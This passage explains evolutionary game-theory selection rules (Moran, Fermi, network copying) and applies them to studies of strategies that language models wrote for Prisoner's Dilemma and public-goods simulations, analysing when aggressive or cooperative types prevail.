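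- the population is large, but N × β is still much less than 1.

The first condition holds for tit-for-tat and constant defection if the match is long enough. The last condition is easy to overlook. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out that the weak-selection limit has to be taken before the large-population limit. If N × β is large, a rare strategy that starts at a disadvantage has almost no chance of taking over.

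Under the one-third rule, weak selection in a large population favors strategy A replacing strategy B if a + 2b > c + 2d, where A earns a against A and b against B, and B earns c against A and d against B.

The 2s are there because, during an invasion, an A agent meets its own type in a third of its interactions on average and the other type in two thirds. With ten-round matches, the sum is 30 + 2 × 9 = 48 for tit-for-tat and 14 + 2 × 10 = 34 for constant defection, so selection favours tit-for-tat's invasion.

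Most populations of language-model agents are too small for the large-population condition, but Nowak and colleagues also give an exact condition for any population size N under weak selection.

Condition for N agents: a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With the usual payoffs, selection favours a lone tit-for-tat agent in a very large population if matches last more than three rounds. Matches must last more than 3.75 rounds with 12 agents, 6.75 with four, and 10.5 with three. Small groups need longer matches because each partner an agent helps is a large part of its competition. The same effect makes spite advantageous in small populations.

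*Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists derivations of the rule for several ways of updating a population besides the Moran process, and discusses cases that violate the rule. Strong selection is a more serious limit on using the rule in simulations. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in finite populations, results for weak selection do not generally carry over to stronger selection. The experiments below use payoffs directly as fitness, so the rule is at best a rough guide to them, and the full formula is safer.

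### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents

In their 2025 experiment, Willis and colleagues ran a Moran process with 12 agents, each of which had an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies per attitude, under three kinds of prompt:

- **Default** describes the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Refine** then asks the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
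- **Prose** describes a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and asks the model to adapt its plan to the game afterwards.

ChatGPT-4o turned all the strategies into code, and the researchers checked the programs by hand. Most cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat, while aggressive strategies typically opened with defection.

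In each generation, every agent played 1,000 rounds against each of the other 11, and its total payoff was its fitness. Populations started with four agents of each attitude (4:4:4) or with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents (8:2:2). In half the conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite. Willis and colleagues used this noise to represent mistakes in carrying out a decision. They ran each condition 100 times.

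Share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents:

| Model and prompt | 4:4:4 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral baseline* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
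| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

With 100 runs, chance moves a result by about 5 percentage points in either direction, and sometimes by 10. All six results from the balanced start without noise are below the baseline by more than that, so selection worked against aggression. The 37 per cent for Claude's refined strategies is too close to 33 to count as an advantage.

The 66 per cent for ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies is what drift alone would produce, and the payoffs explain why. An aggressive agent averaged 1.81 points a round against other aggressive agents and about 2.18 against cooperative or neutral ones. A cooperative or neutral agent averaged 1.55 against an aggressive one and 2.99 against the rest. In the balanced population, this gives aggressive agents 2.08 points a round and the others 2.47. With eight aggressive agents, both groups average 1.94, so selection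 initially favours neither.

These averages alone predict the results fairly well. If we treat cooperative and neutral agents as one type, the fixation formula predicts that aggressive agents will take over in 21 per cent of runs from the balanced start and 61 per cent from the aggressive one. Willis and colleagues found 14 and 66 per cent, which is about as close as we can expect from 100 runs.

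The same payoffs show that weak-selection results can mislead. Under the weak-selection condition for 12 agents, selection should favour a single cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones. But with the actual payoffs as fitness, the full formula gives that agent an 8.0 per cent chance of taking over, slightly less than the 8.3 per cent it would have without selection.

### What noise does to selection

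Noise raised the share of aggressive takeovers in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a sudden defection might then be a mistake rather than a deliberate choice, and opponents may therefore be slower to retaliate.

The payoffs for Claude's refined strategies suggest a different explanation. In a balanced population, noise barely changed an aggressive agent's average payoff, which went from 2.04 to 2.03 points a round. A cooperative agent's average fell from 2.51 to 2.06 because cooperative agents kept punishing each other for accidental defections. Their lead over aggressive agents shrank from 23 per cent to 1 per cent. With a lead that small, drift decided most runs, and aggressive takeovers rose from 16 per cent to about the neutral level.

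So noise can increase aggressive takeovers without giving aggression any advantage. Detecting and punishing aggression better would be the way to prevent takeovers if noise made aggression profitable, but more forgiving strategies would probably help more if noise mainly stops cooperators from cooperating.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study kept the same prompts, game, noise, starting mixes and population size, but used 500 runs per condition, which reduces the typical error from chance to about 2 percentage points.

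Share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents:

| Model and prompt | 4:4:4 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neutral baseline* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
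| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

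Without noise, aggressive agents never beat the baseline, even when they started as the majority. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Default prompt, eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, but aggressive agents took over in only 12 per cent of runs. With that starting mix, aggressive agents averaged 1.32 points a round and cooperative agents averaged 2.19. The fixation formula predicts a takeover in 13 per cent of runs if neutral agents do as well as cooperative ones.

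With noise, the figure for the same strategies jumps to 60 per cent. That is still below the baseline of 67, so the increase does not show that noise made aggression successful. Most of the results with noise are close to their baselines, as one would expect if noise mainly weakens selection.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a real exception. With noise, its Prose strategies led to aggressive takeovers in 40 per cent of runs from the balanced start and 77 per cent from the aggressive start, both well above the baseline. Its Refine strategies led to aggressive takeovers in 73 per cent of runs from the aggressive start. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70 per cent with the Prose prompt, but that could easily be due to chance.

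Zúñiga Bolívar also introduces an index, the average payoff of aggressive agents divided by that of cooperative agents, with all three kinds of opponent weighted equally. It ranges from 0.454 for GPT-5.4 Mini's Default strategies to 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's refined ones. Refining the strategies raised the index for all four models, which suggests that self-criticism improves aggressive strategies more than cooperative ones.

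But an average over opponents can hide the payoffs that decide a takeover. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default strategies and Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose strategies have almost the same index, 0.81 and 0.82, yet from the aggressive start without noise they led to aggressive takeovers in 36 and 65 per cent of runs respectively. When most agents are aggressive, the outcome depends on how well each type does against aggressive opponents. Against those opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative agents earned 2.40 points a round and its aggressive agents 1.99, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative agents earned 0.99 and its aggressive agents 1.29.

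With Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default strategies, cooperative and neutral agents each won about 49 per cent of balanced runs, with neutral agents ahead by four runs in 500. The two attitudes produced such similar strategies that drift must have decided most contests between them. The win rate of aggressive agents is therefore a more informative measure than which of the other two types won more often.

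Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does. That is plausible when comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.4 Mini, but the two Gemini models also differ a lot from each other. Differences in coding may contribute to the results, because each provider's model coded its own strategies, whereas ChatGPT-4o coded all of them in the 2025 experiment.

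Results were also less stable across model generations than the balanced start alone suggests. With Default strategies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly identical rates of aggressive takeover from that start, at 4 and 2 per cent, but the rates from the aggressive start were 36 and 12 per cent. These results do not establish how larger populations behave, and Willis and colleagues later found selfish agents taking over in those.

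All 500 runs in a condition use the same 75 strategies, so adding runs gives a more precise result for those strategies but doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote a new set. An error in the first version of the study suggests that a new set could change the result. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets had only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75, and after Zúñiga Bolívar regenerated them, the most frequent winner among the refined strategies changed from neutral to cooperative. Running five sets of strategies 100 times each would probably be more informative than running one set 500 times.

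### Why agents draw a new strategy for every match

Willis and colleagues made agents draw a new strategy at random before each match, a rule that Zúñiga Bolívar kept. They did this both to represent users who have a new strategy written for each encounter and to prevent selection among strategies that share an attitude. They wanted to measure the typical result of asking a model to be aggressive rather than the success of the best aggressive strategy it happened to write.

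Selection therefore can't act on individual strategies. Suppose one of the 25 aggressive strategies is good and the other 24 are poor. An agent that draws the good one wins that match and may leave a copy. But the copy inherits only the label "aggressive", so it has a 1 in 25 chance of drawing the same strategy in its next match. After 100 generations, the average aggressive agent plays as it did at the start.

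If each agent kept one strategy and passed it on, the brilliant strategy could spread through the population. Willis and colleagues report that strategies with the same attitude varied considerably in performance, so selection would have had differences to act on. With inherited strategies, the same texts and the same game might well have produced aggressive takeovers more often, or less often if the best strategy was cooperative.

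The repeated draws also reduce the role of luck. Each agent's fitness is a total over 11 matches, each with its own draw, so it usually stays fairly close to the average for its attitude. This is probably why the fixation formula, which uses only averages, predicts the results so well.

### Squared payoffs and whole agents

Payne and Alloui-Cros also let successful types reproduce more, but without a lottery. Their tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, 24 agents in all. Each tournament had five phases, and after each of the first four, the program recalculated the number of copies of each type.

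New number of copies: old number × (type's average score per move ÷ average over all types)².

The program rounded the result to a whole number. It then removed agents from the lowest-scoring type if the total was above 24, or added copies of the highest-scoring type if the total was below 24. Squaring makes selection stronger, so a type that scores 10 per cent above average grows by 21 per cent before rounding.

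Rounding has the opposite effect on small groups. A type with two copies gains a third only if its raw number reaches 2.5, which takes a score about 12 per cent above average, and loses one only if its score is about 13 per cent below. A type with seven copies gains another with a score just 3.5 per cent above average. The rule therefore amplifies small advantages only after a type has grown.

This changes how we should read one of the main results. When each match had a 25 per cent chance of ending after every round, the population with the newer models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did not change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this setting as an "equilibrium sweet spot" in which many strategies can coexist. But the population would also have stayed the same if some strategies had been consistently 10 per cent better than others. A Moran process with the same scores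 would have kept changing until one type was left.

The differences were large enough to matter when matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round:

| Type | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine others | 18 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

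Gemini cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96 per cent. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, was the only other survivor. In matches this short, a strategy's success depends almost entirely on opening with a defection.

Even so, the two models had almost equal average scores over the whole tournament, 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that a type only has to beat the average of its own phase. The overall averages are close because GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to earn points from. Gemini's average includes the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors and earned about 1 point per move. Pooling scores over generations can hide a large advantage, so fitness should be compared within each generation.

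When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, the newer models survived but did not dominate. GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two, while a program that infers an opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves rose from two copies to seven. Some of that rise may come from the correction to 24 agents, which gives every unfilled place to the top scorer. In a separate tournament that began with four copies each of five types, Gemini and the same program finished with six each, Claude 3 Haiku with five, GPT-4o mini with three and a random player with none.

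The rule involves no random draw, so equal scores would leave the population unchanged, and any growth must come from differences in scores. Those scores still depend on luck, because match lengths, the random player's moves and the models' own answers all vary. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. The extinction of GPT-4o mini at 75 per cent is more convincing, and that tournament would have been easy to repeat, because the model made only 194 decisions in it.

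## Copying a better-paid peer

Under the Fermi rule, an agent uses only its own score and that of one randomly chosen peer, then either copies the peer's type or keeps its own. Truncation and the Moran process both need the score of every agent.

Probability of copying: p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

The parameter β is the selection strength. The formula comes from physics, where 1/β corresponds to temperature. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) used it in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* to describe selection of any strength with a single rule.

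At β = 0, the agent copies the peer half the time regardless of payoff, so only drift remains. As β grows, payoffs matter more. In the limit of large β, the agent always copies a better-paid peer and never a worse-paid one, however small the difference. At intermediate values, it sometimes copies a worse-paid peer. At β = 1, for example, it has a 27 per cent chance of copying a peer that earned 1 unit less.

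When two agents have equal payoffs, the probability that one copies the other is one half at any β. If every agent makes one comparison per generation, about half of them copy another agent even when all strategies are equally good. Drift is then nearly as fast as when truncation replaces half of the population.

Constants and multipliers affect the Fermi rule in the opposite way to a Moran process that uses payoffs as fitness. Giving every agent ten extra units changes nothing, because the payoff gap stays the same. Doubling every payoff doubles the gap, which has the same effect as doubling β. The fixation formula for a constant advantage still works. Traulsen and colleagues show that if type A always earns d units more than type B, A spreads as if its relative fitness were r = e^(βd).

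### Selection strength depends on the payoff scale

A value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the payoff scale. If the program rescales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, for example, the largest possible gap is 1.

Probability of copying a better-paid peer:

| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

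At β = 1, a single decision is fairly random even with the largest payoff gap, but small differences add up when every agent makes a comparison in every generation. In a large population, a type with a steady payoff lead of 0.1 would grow from 50 to 90 per cent in about 176 generations at β = 0.25, 44 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 4.

Selection can also be strong when β is small if the payoffs are large. Traulsen and colleagues give an example with 20 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent adds up its payoffs against all 19 others. Defectors earn 21 units more than cooperators. With β = 0.01 and ten cooperators at the start, cooperators take over in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent under pure drift. If agents compared their average payoff per opponent instead, the difference would be 1.1 units and cooperators would take over in 47 per cent of runs. With total payoffs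 and β = 0.1, cooperators would take over less than once in a billion runs.

Published values of β are therefore hard to compare. Studies of copying between neighbours on a network often report a noise parameter K instead. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) gives the conversion β = 1/K, so the common choice of K = 0.1 means β = 10. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses the same K but adds up payoffs over all of an agent's partners, so selection tends to be stronger among agents with many partners.

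The same β can give different copying probabilities in two studies if their payoffs are on different scales. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated a population whose members judge each other by norms taken from language models. They used β = 1 and a benefit of five times the cost of helping. If helping costs 1 unit, someone who always helps earns about 1 unit less than a defector who receives as much help, and copies the defector with a probability of 73 per cent. If payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, the same β would give that probability only for the largest gap the game allows.

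A paper that uses the Fermi rule should therefore report both β and the typical payoff gap between types, and say whether payoffs are totals or averages.

### When the models can read the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies all the payoffs in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling makes no difference in standard game theory, because the best replies stay the same, but it matters under the Fermi rule, which multiplies payoffs by β. Payoffs ten times as large with β = 0.1 give the same result as the original payoffs with β = 1.

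They calculated the effect for a population of 100 agents with four possible strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. β stayed at 0.1, and agents made the wrong move 5 per cent of the time. With the smallest payoffs, constant defectors made up 27 per cent of the population in the long run, close to the 25 per cent that drift would give. Their share was 61 per cent with the original payoffs, 97 per cent with payoffs ten times as large, and practically 100 per cent with larger payoffs still.

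Stronger selection doesn't always help defectors. When agents made no mistakes, the defectors' share rose from 26 to 32 per cent between the two smallest payoff scales, then fell to 27 per cent at twice the original payoffs, because tit-for-tat loses only the opening round to a defector. Their share climbed towards 100 per cent only at larger scales.

Han and colleagues also had five language models play the game against copies of themselves, with the scaled payoffs in the prompt. Overall, the models moved the other way, and the share of their play that most resembled constant defection fell from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest. Most of the fall came from Grok 4.20 (from 67 to 9 per cent) and GPT-5.4 Nano (from 46 to 18). Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and the Gemini and Qwen models became slightly more inclined to defect.

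In the language-model games, the models responded to different numbers in their prompts and nothing evolved, so the results don't refute the evolutionary calculation. But if an experimenter combines the games with evolution and multiplies the payoffs in both the prompt and the Fermi rule, the agents may behave differently and selection becomes stronger, which mixes the two effects. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the numbers in the prompt fixed and changing only β in the program.

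### An experiment with 512 simulated users

Willis and colleagues (2026) used the Fermi rule in a population of 512 agents. Agents copied a label that combined a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with a Selfish or Collective attitude. For each game, the models wrote their strategies in ordinary language and then translated them into code. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word.

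Each generation goes as follows:

1. The program forms random groups of 4 or 64 until every agent has played four games of 20 rounds.
2. It adds up each agent's rewards and rescales the total, so that 0 is the lowest an agent could possibly get and 1 the highest.
3. Each agent picks a random peer and copies its label according to the Fermi rule, with β = 1.
4. Each part of each label has a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating, which changes about 2.6 labels per generation in the whole population.
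5. Any agent whose label has changed draws a new strategy from the set for that label.

An agent that copies a peer with the same label keeps its own strategy. During a game, agents see how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones.

Besides the public goods game with doubled contributions, the agents played two other games. In the **collective-risk game**, every agent receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra unit. In the **common-pool game**, agents harvest a shared resource. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock, while an intensive one takes its full share. The stock regrows completely if everyone is restrained, but it is permanently depleted if everyone takes a full share in the same round.

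Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
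|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Without selection, the Collective share would be expected to settle at 50 per cent, because mutation turns Selfish agents into Collective ones as readily as the reverse. The share ended above 50 per cent only in the common-pool game with groups of four. In the public goods game, selection favoured Selfish agents even in small groups, though much less than in large ones.

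In the public goods game, welfare is the share of possible contributions that agents made. Groups of four scored 65 per cent even though most agents were Selfish, which shows that many Selfish strategies contribute. In the collective-risk game, groups of 64 scored 23 per cent. They would have scored 24 per cent if nobody had contributed, so cooperation achieved nothing. Groups of four scored 57 per cent, well above the 14 per cent they would have scored without any contributions.

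### Why small groups helped cooperation

The population had 512 agents in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the groups that play together. Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. Small random groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective agents, and if those groups do much better than others, the Collective label can spread even though Selfish agents do better in most mixed groups.

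*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves that the Fermi rule and the Moran process both put an upper limit on cooperation in games where defectors outscore cooperators, because agents learn only from what others currently earn. If all 512 agents played one public goods game together, every free-rider would outscore every contributor, so the limit would apply. Splitting the agents into many separate groups is a way around it, because a contributor in a group with many contributors can outscore a free-rider in a group with few.

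The common-pool game shows this most clearly. Suppose that some agents always take a full share and the others are always restrained. With the study's settings, agents in a group of four earn the following over 20 rounds:

| Agents taking a full share | Each of them earns | Each restrained agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

In every mixed group, intensive agents earn twice as much as restrained ones. But they are more often in groups that ruin the resource, because each of them contributes to the ruin. If half of the population is restrained and groups form at random, restrained agents average 16.4 units and intensive agents 13.3, so the restrained type spreads. Its advantage disappears once nearly everyone is restrained, because a lone intensive agent then earns 46 units instead of 40.

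In groups of 64, the same population gives the opposite result. Nearly all groups contain between 24 and 40 restrained agents, too few to stop the stock from collapsing. In an evenly split group, intensive agents earn about 12 units and restrained ones about 6. Even in a group with 40 restrained agents, the restrained ones earn only about 12, so groups with more restrained agents cannot make up for the loss.

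In the public goods game, random grouping does not help agents that contribute unconditionally, since free-riders, which never contribute, are just as likely to have generous partners. Contributors have to respond to what others do. One way is to contribute in the first round, and later only if everybody else contributed in the round before. Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to this rule on average. Four agents that follow it earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. If their group includes a free-rider, contributions stop after the first round and each agent following the rule earns about 20. On average, these agents earn more than free-riders if they make up at least 30 per cent of the population. In groups of 64, they would have to make up 95 per cent, because a single free-rider is still enough to end cooperation.

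A more tolerant rule would keep cooperation going in a large group with some free-riders, but the free-riders would earn almost 1 unit more than contributors in every round.

The collective-risk game is harder for contributors even in small groups. In a group of four, a contribution costs 1 unit and makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three agents contributes. In randomly formed groups, the chance of this is at most 44 per cent, so an unconditional contribution returns no more than 0.89 units on average. Willis and colleagues add that the Collective strategies contributed too often. When most of a group is Collective, an agent can stop contributing without any risk that the group will miss its target.

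Rescaling the payoffs cannot explain the difference between group sizes, at least in the public goods game. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 units in a group of four and by 0.97 in a group of 64. As shares of the possible payoff range, these losses are 0.25 and 0.33. The rescaling therefore made selection against contributors differ less between the two group sizes than the original payoffs would have.

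### Weaker and stronger selection

Willis and colleagues repeated all the simulations with β = 0.25 and β = 4. Each cell gives the Collective share, followed by welfare:

| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53%, 71% | 40%, 65% | 18%, 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26%, 67% | 18%, 57% | 24%, 56% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61%, 83% | 56%, 91% | 12%, 94% |
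| Public goods, 64 | 23%, 19% | 11%, 4% | 4%, 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24%, 26% | 9%, 23% | 3%, 24% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36%, 24% | 19%, 15% | 6%, 8% |

Larger groups had lower welfare at every selection strength β, so that conclusion is fairly robust. The Collective shares are not robust, since in the public goods game with groups of four they ranged from a small minority to a majority depending on β.

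At β = 0.25, however, selection was too weak to separate most of the six labels, so the 53 per cent is not much of a success for Collective agents. Drift and mutation alone would give each label about 17 per cent. Five had 17 or 18 per cent, and only GPT's Selfish label was lower, at 12. At β = 4, by contrast, Gemini's and Claude's Selfish labels reached 40 and 33 per cent.

In the common-pool game with groups of four, welfare rose with selection strength β, while the Collective share fell from 61 to 12 per cent. Welfare rose because Gemini's strategies did well whatever the mix of attitudes, and stronger selection helped them replace the other models' strategies. Gemini's two labels together grew from 56 per cent of the population at β = 0.25 to 84 and then 98 per cent as β increased.

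Gemini's Collective and Selfish strategies had shares of 43 and 41 per cent at β = 1, and 11 and 87 per cent at β = 4. The Selfish strategies probably earned slightly more, but the difference was too small to matter much under moderate selection. The agents that took over, though labelled Selfish, still harvested carefully enough to keep welfare at 94 per cent. In a group of 64 agents, welfare reached only 50 per cent even when all the strategies were Gemini's Collective ones.

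In the collective-risk game with groups of four, the Collective share fell and then rose. Willis and colleagues don't explain this, but most of the increase comes from one model. The share of GPT's Collective label doubled from 9 to 18 per cent between β = 1 and β = 4, while the shares of Claude's and Gemini's shrank. Selection acts on the whole label, which combines a model and an attitude, so an attitude can spread because it belongs to a successful model. Experimenters who want to know whether agents became more cooperative should therefore report how often they cooperated, as well as the share of each label.

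### More games per generation

The number of games agents play before comparing payoffs could also matter. An agent's score depends heavily on which groups it happened to join if it plays only a few games, but good and bad groups average out over many. Willis and colleagues expected playing few games to help group selection, because some Collective agents would by luck play only in good groups and get very high scores.

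Increasing the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 at β = 1 changed the Collective shares and welfare figures by at most 2 percentage points.

One reason may be that group selection doesn't depend on lucky agents. In the common-pool example, the averages of 16.4 and 13.3 already include every possible group. Playing more games brings each agent's score closer to its type's average without changing that average.

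The other reason is the shape of the Fermi rule. As Traulsen and Hauert explain, the copying probability is close to a straight line when selection is weak and close to a step when it is strong. On a straight line, lucky and unlucky comparisons cancel out. Suppose a peer's type is better by 0.1 on average, but luck makes the observed gap either +0.7 or −0.5, with equal chances. At β = 1, an agent copies that peer 52 per cent of the time with or without luck. At β = 4, the probability is 60 per cent without luck but only 53 per cent with it.

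Luck can therefore weaken strong selection considerably. The test with 16 games used only β = 1, so the number of games could still matter at β = 4.

### What the simulation represents

Each act of copying represents a user switching assistants. Willis and colleagues present their results as showing where such a population would tend to settle, without predicting how quickly any real group of users would get there. They chose β = 1 because it is a standard, moderate value, and did not base it on data about how users respond to a better assistant.

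Willis and colleagues list several simplifications in the games besides the omission of brand loyalty and switching costs. Agents have only two actions, remain anonymous and cannot communicate. Their strategies can react to earlier rounds, but the model cannot revise a strategy during a game. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputation systems, communication channels or limits on what agents may do could prevent the poor outcomes in large groups, but they did not test any of these.

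Under the Fermi rule, a user who compares assistants with an equally satisfied peer adopts the peer's assistant half the time, which seems too often for real customers. The rule also assumes that what works for one user will work for another. Foster and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when individuals differ, because an agent may copy a successful peer without considering whether the same strategy would work in its own situation. For example, a company with a large budget and a private customer may need very different assistants.

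## Copying neighbours on a network, and agents who decide for themselves

In the 512-agent simulations, any agent could meet and copy any other, but real users mostly hear about assistants from a few people they know. A network represents this by letting each agent play with and copy only the neighbours it is linked to. Cooperators can then form clusters and earn most of their payoff from each other.

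### Copying the best neighbour

Nowak and May showed in 1992 that a simple rule can let such clusters persist. Their agents sit on a square grid, and each plays a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the eight agents around it. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector playing a cooperator gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. Every agent then copies its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher than it did.

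A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and switches. A 3×3 block of cooperators does much better, as Segovia-Martin (2026) shows in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*:

| Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 |
| Best-placed defector outside the block | 3T |

The eight outer cooperators all touch the centre, which earns 8, so they keep cooperating as long as the best-placed defector's payoff, 3T, is below 8. That defector touches a cooperator that earns 5. If T is below 5/3, the defector earns less than 5 and switches, so the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks.

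Segovia-Martin ran this rule 1,000 times for each value of T on a grid of 10,000 agents, about half of them cooperators at the start. After 100 steps, cooperators made up 43 per cent of the population at T = 1.60, 21 per cent at 1.65 and 0.02 per cent at 1.67. Complete blocks of cooperators can survive at much higher values of T, but they rarely form from a random start. At T = 1.7, a block of nine cooperators placed by hand could last indefinitely, but the same nine would probably all disappear if they were scattered.

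The shape of the network also affects cooperation. When each agent had eight randomly chosen neighbours, compact blocks could not form, and cooperation was already down to 19 per cent at T = 1.45.

Copying the best neighbour works like truncation on a small scale, because only the order of the scores matters. Unlike truncation or the Fermi rule, it causes no drift among agents with equal scores, since they never switch.

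Adding a constant to the payoffs can change the result if some agents have more neighbours than others, because an extra unit per game gives 16 units to an agent with 16 neighbours and 2 units to an agent with 2. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009) note this problem for a related rule that uses total payoffs.

### Why the order of removal and copying matters

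A Moran process can also run on a network, and there it makes a difference whether removal or copying comes first.

- **Death-birth:** The program removes a random agent. Its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness.
- **Birth-death:** The program picks a parent from the whole population, with chances proportional to fitness. The parent's copy replaces a random neighbour.

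Ohtsuki and colleagues (2006) compared the two in a game where a cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours and each neighbour gains b. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* summarises their result:

Death-birth favours cooperation if b/c > k. Birth-death never does.

The result assumes weak selection. According to *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, it also relies on an approximation in which only an agent's immediate neighbours influence its type. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that birth-death updating does not favour cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement.

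This happens because of which agents compete. Local copying puts agents of the same type next to each other. If we ignore one of an agent's k links, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour among the other k − 1 than a defector has.

Under death-birth, a cooperator and a defector that both neighbour the removed agent compete to replace it. The removed agent treated both alike, so what they received from it doesn't affect the comparison. The cooperator receives b more than the defector from its other neighbours, but gives up kc by cooperating. It therefore has the advantage if b is greater than kc.

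Under birth-death updating, a type spreads when its copy replaces a neighbour of the other type, so the two rivals are neighbours. The cooperator therefore gives b to its rival and gets nothing back from it. This cancels the extra b the cooperator gets from its other neighbours, leaving only the cost of cooperating.

For example, if k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator is ahead by 5 − 4 = 1 under death-birth and behind by 4 under birth-death.

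Payoffs can also decide which agent the program removes instead of which it copies. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares all four possibilities:

| First step | Second step | Can selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a random agent | Copy a neighbour, preferably a high earner | Yes |
| Copy a random agent | Replace a neighbour, preferably a low earner | Yes |
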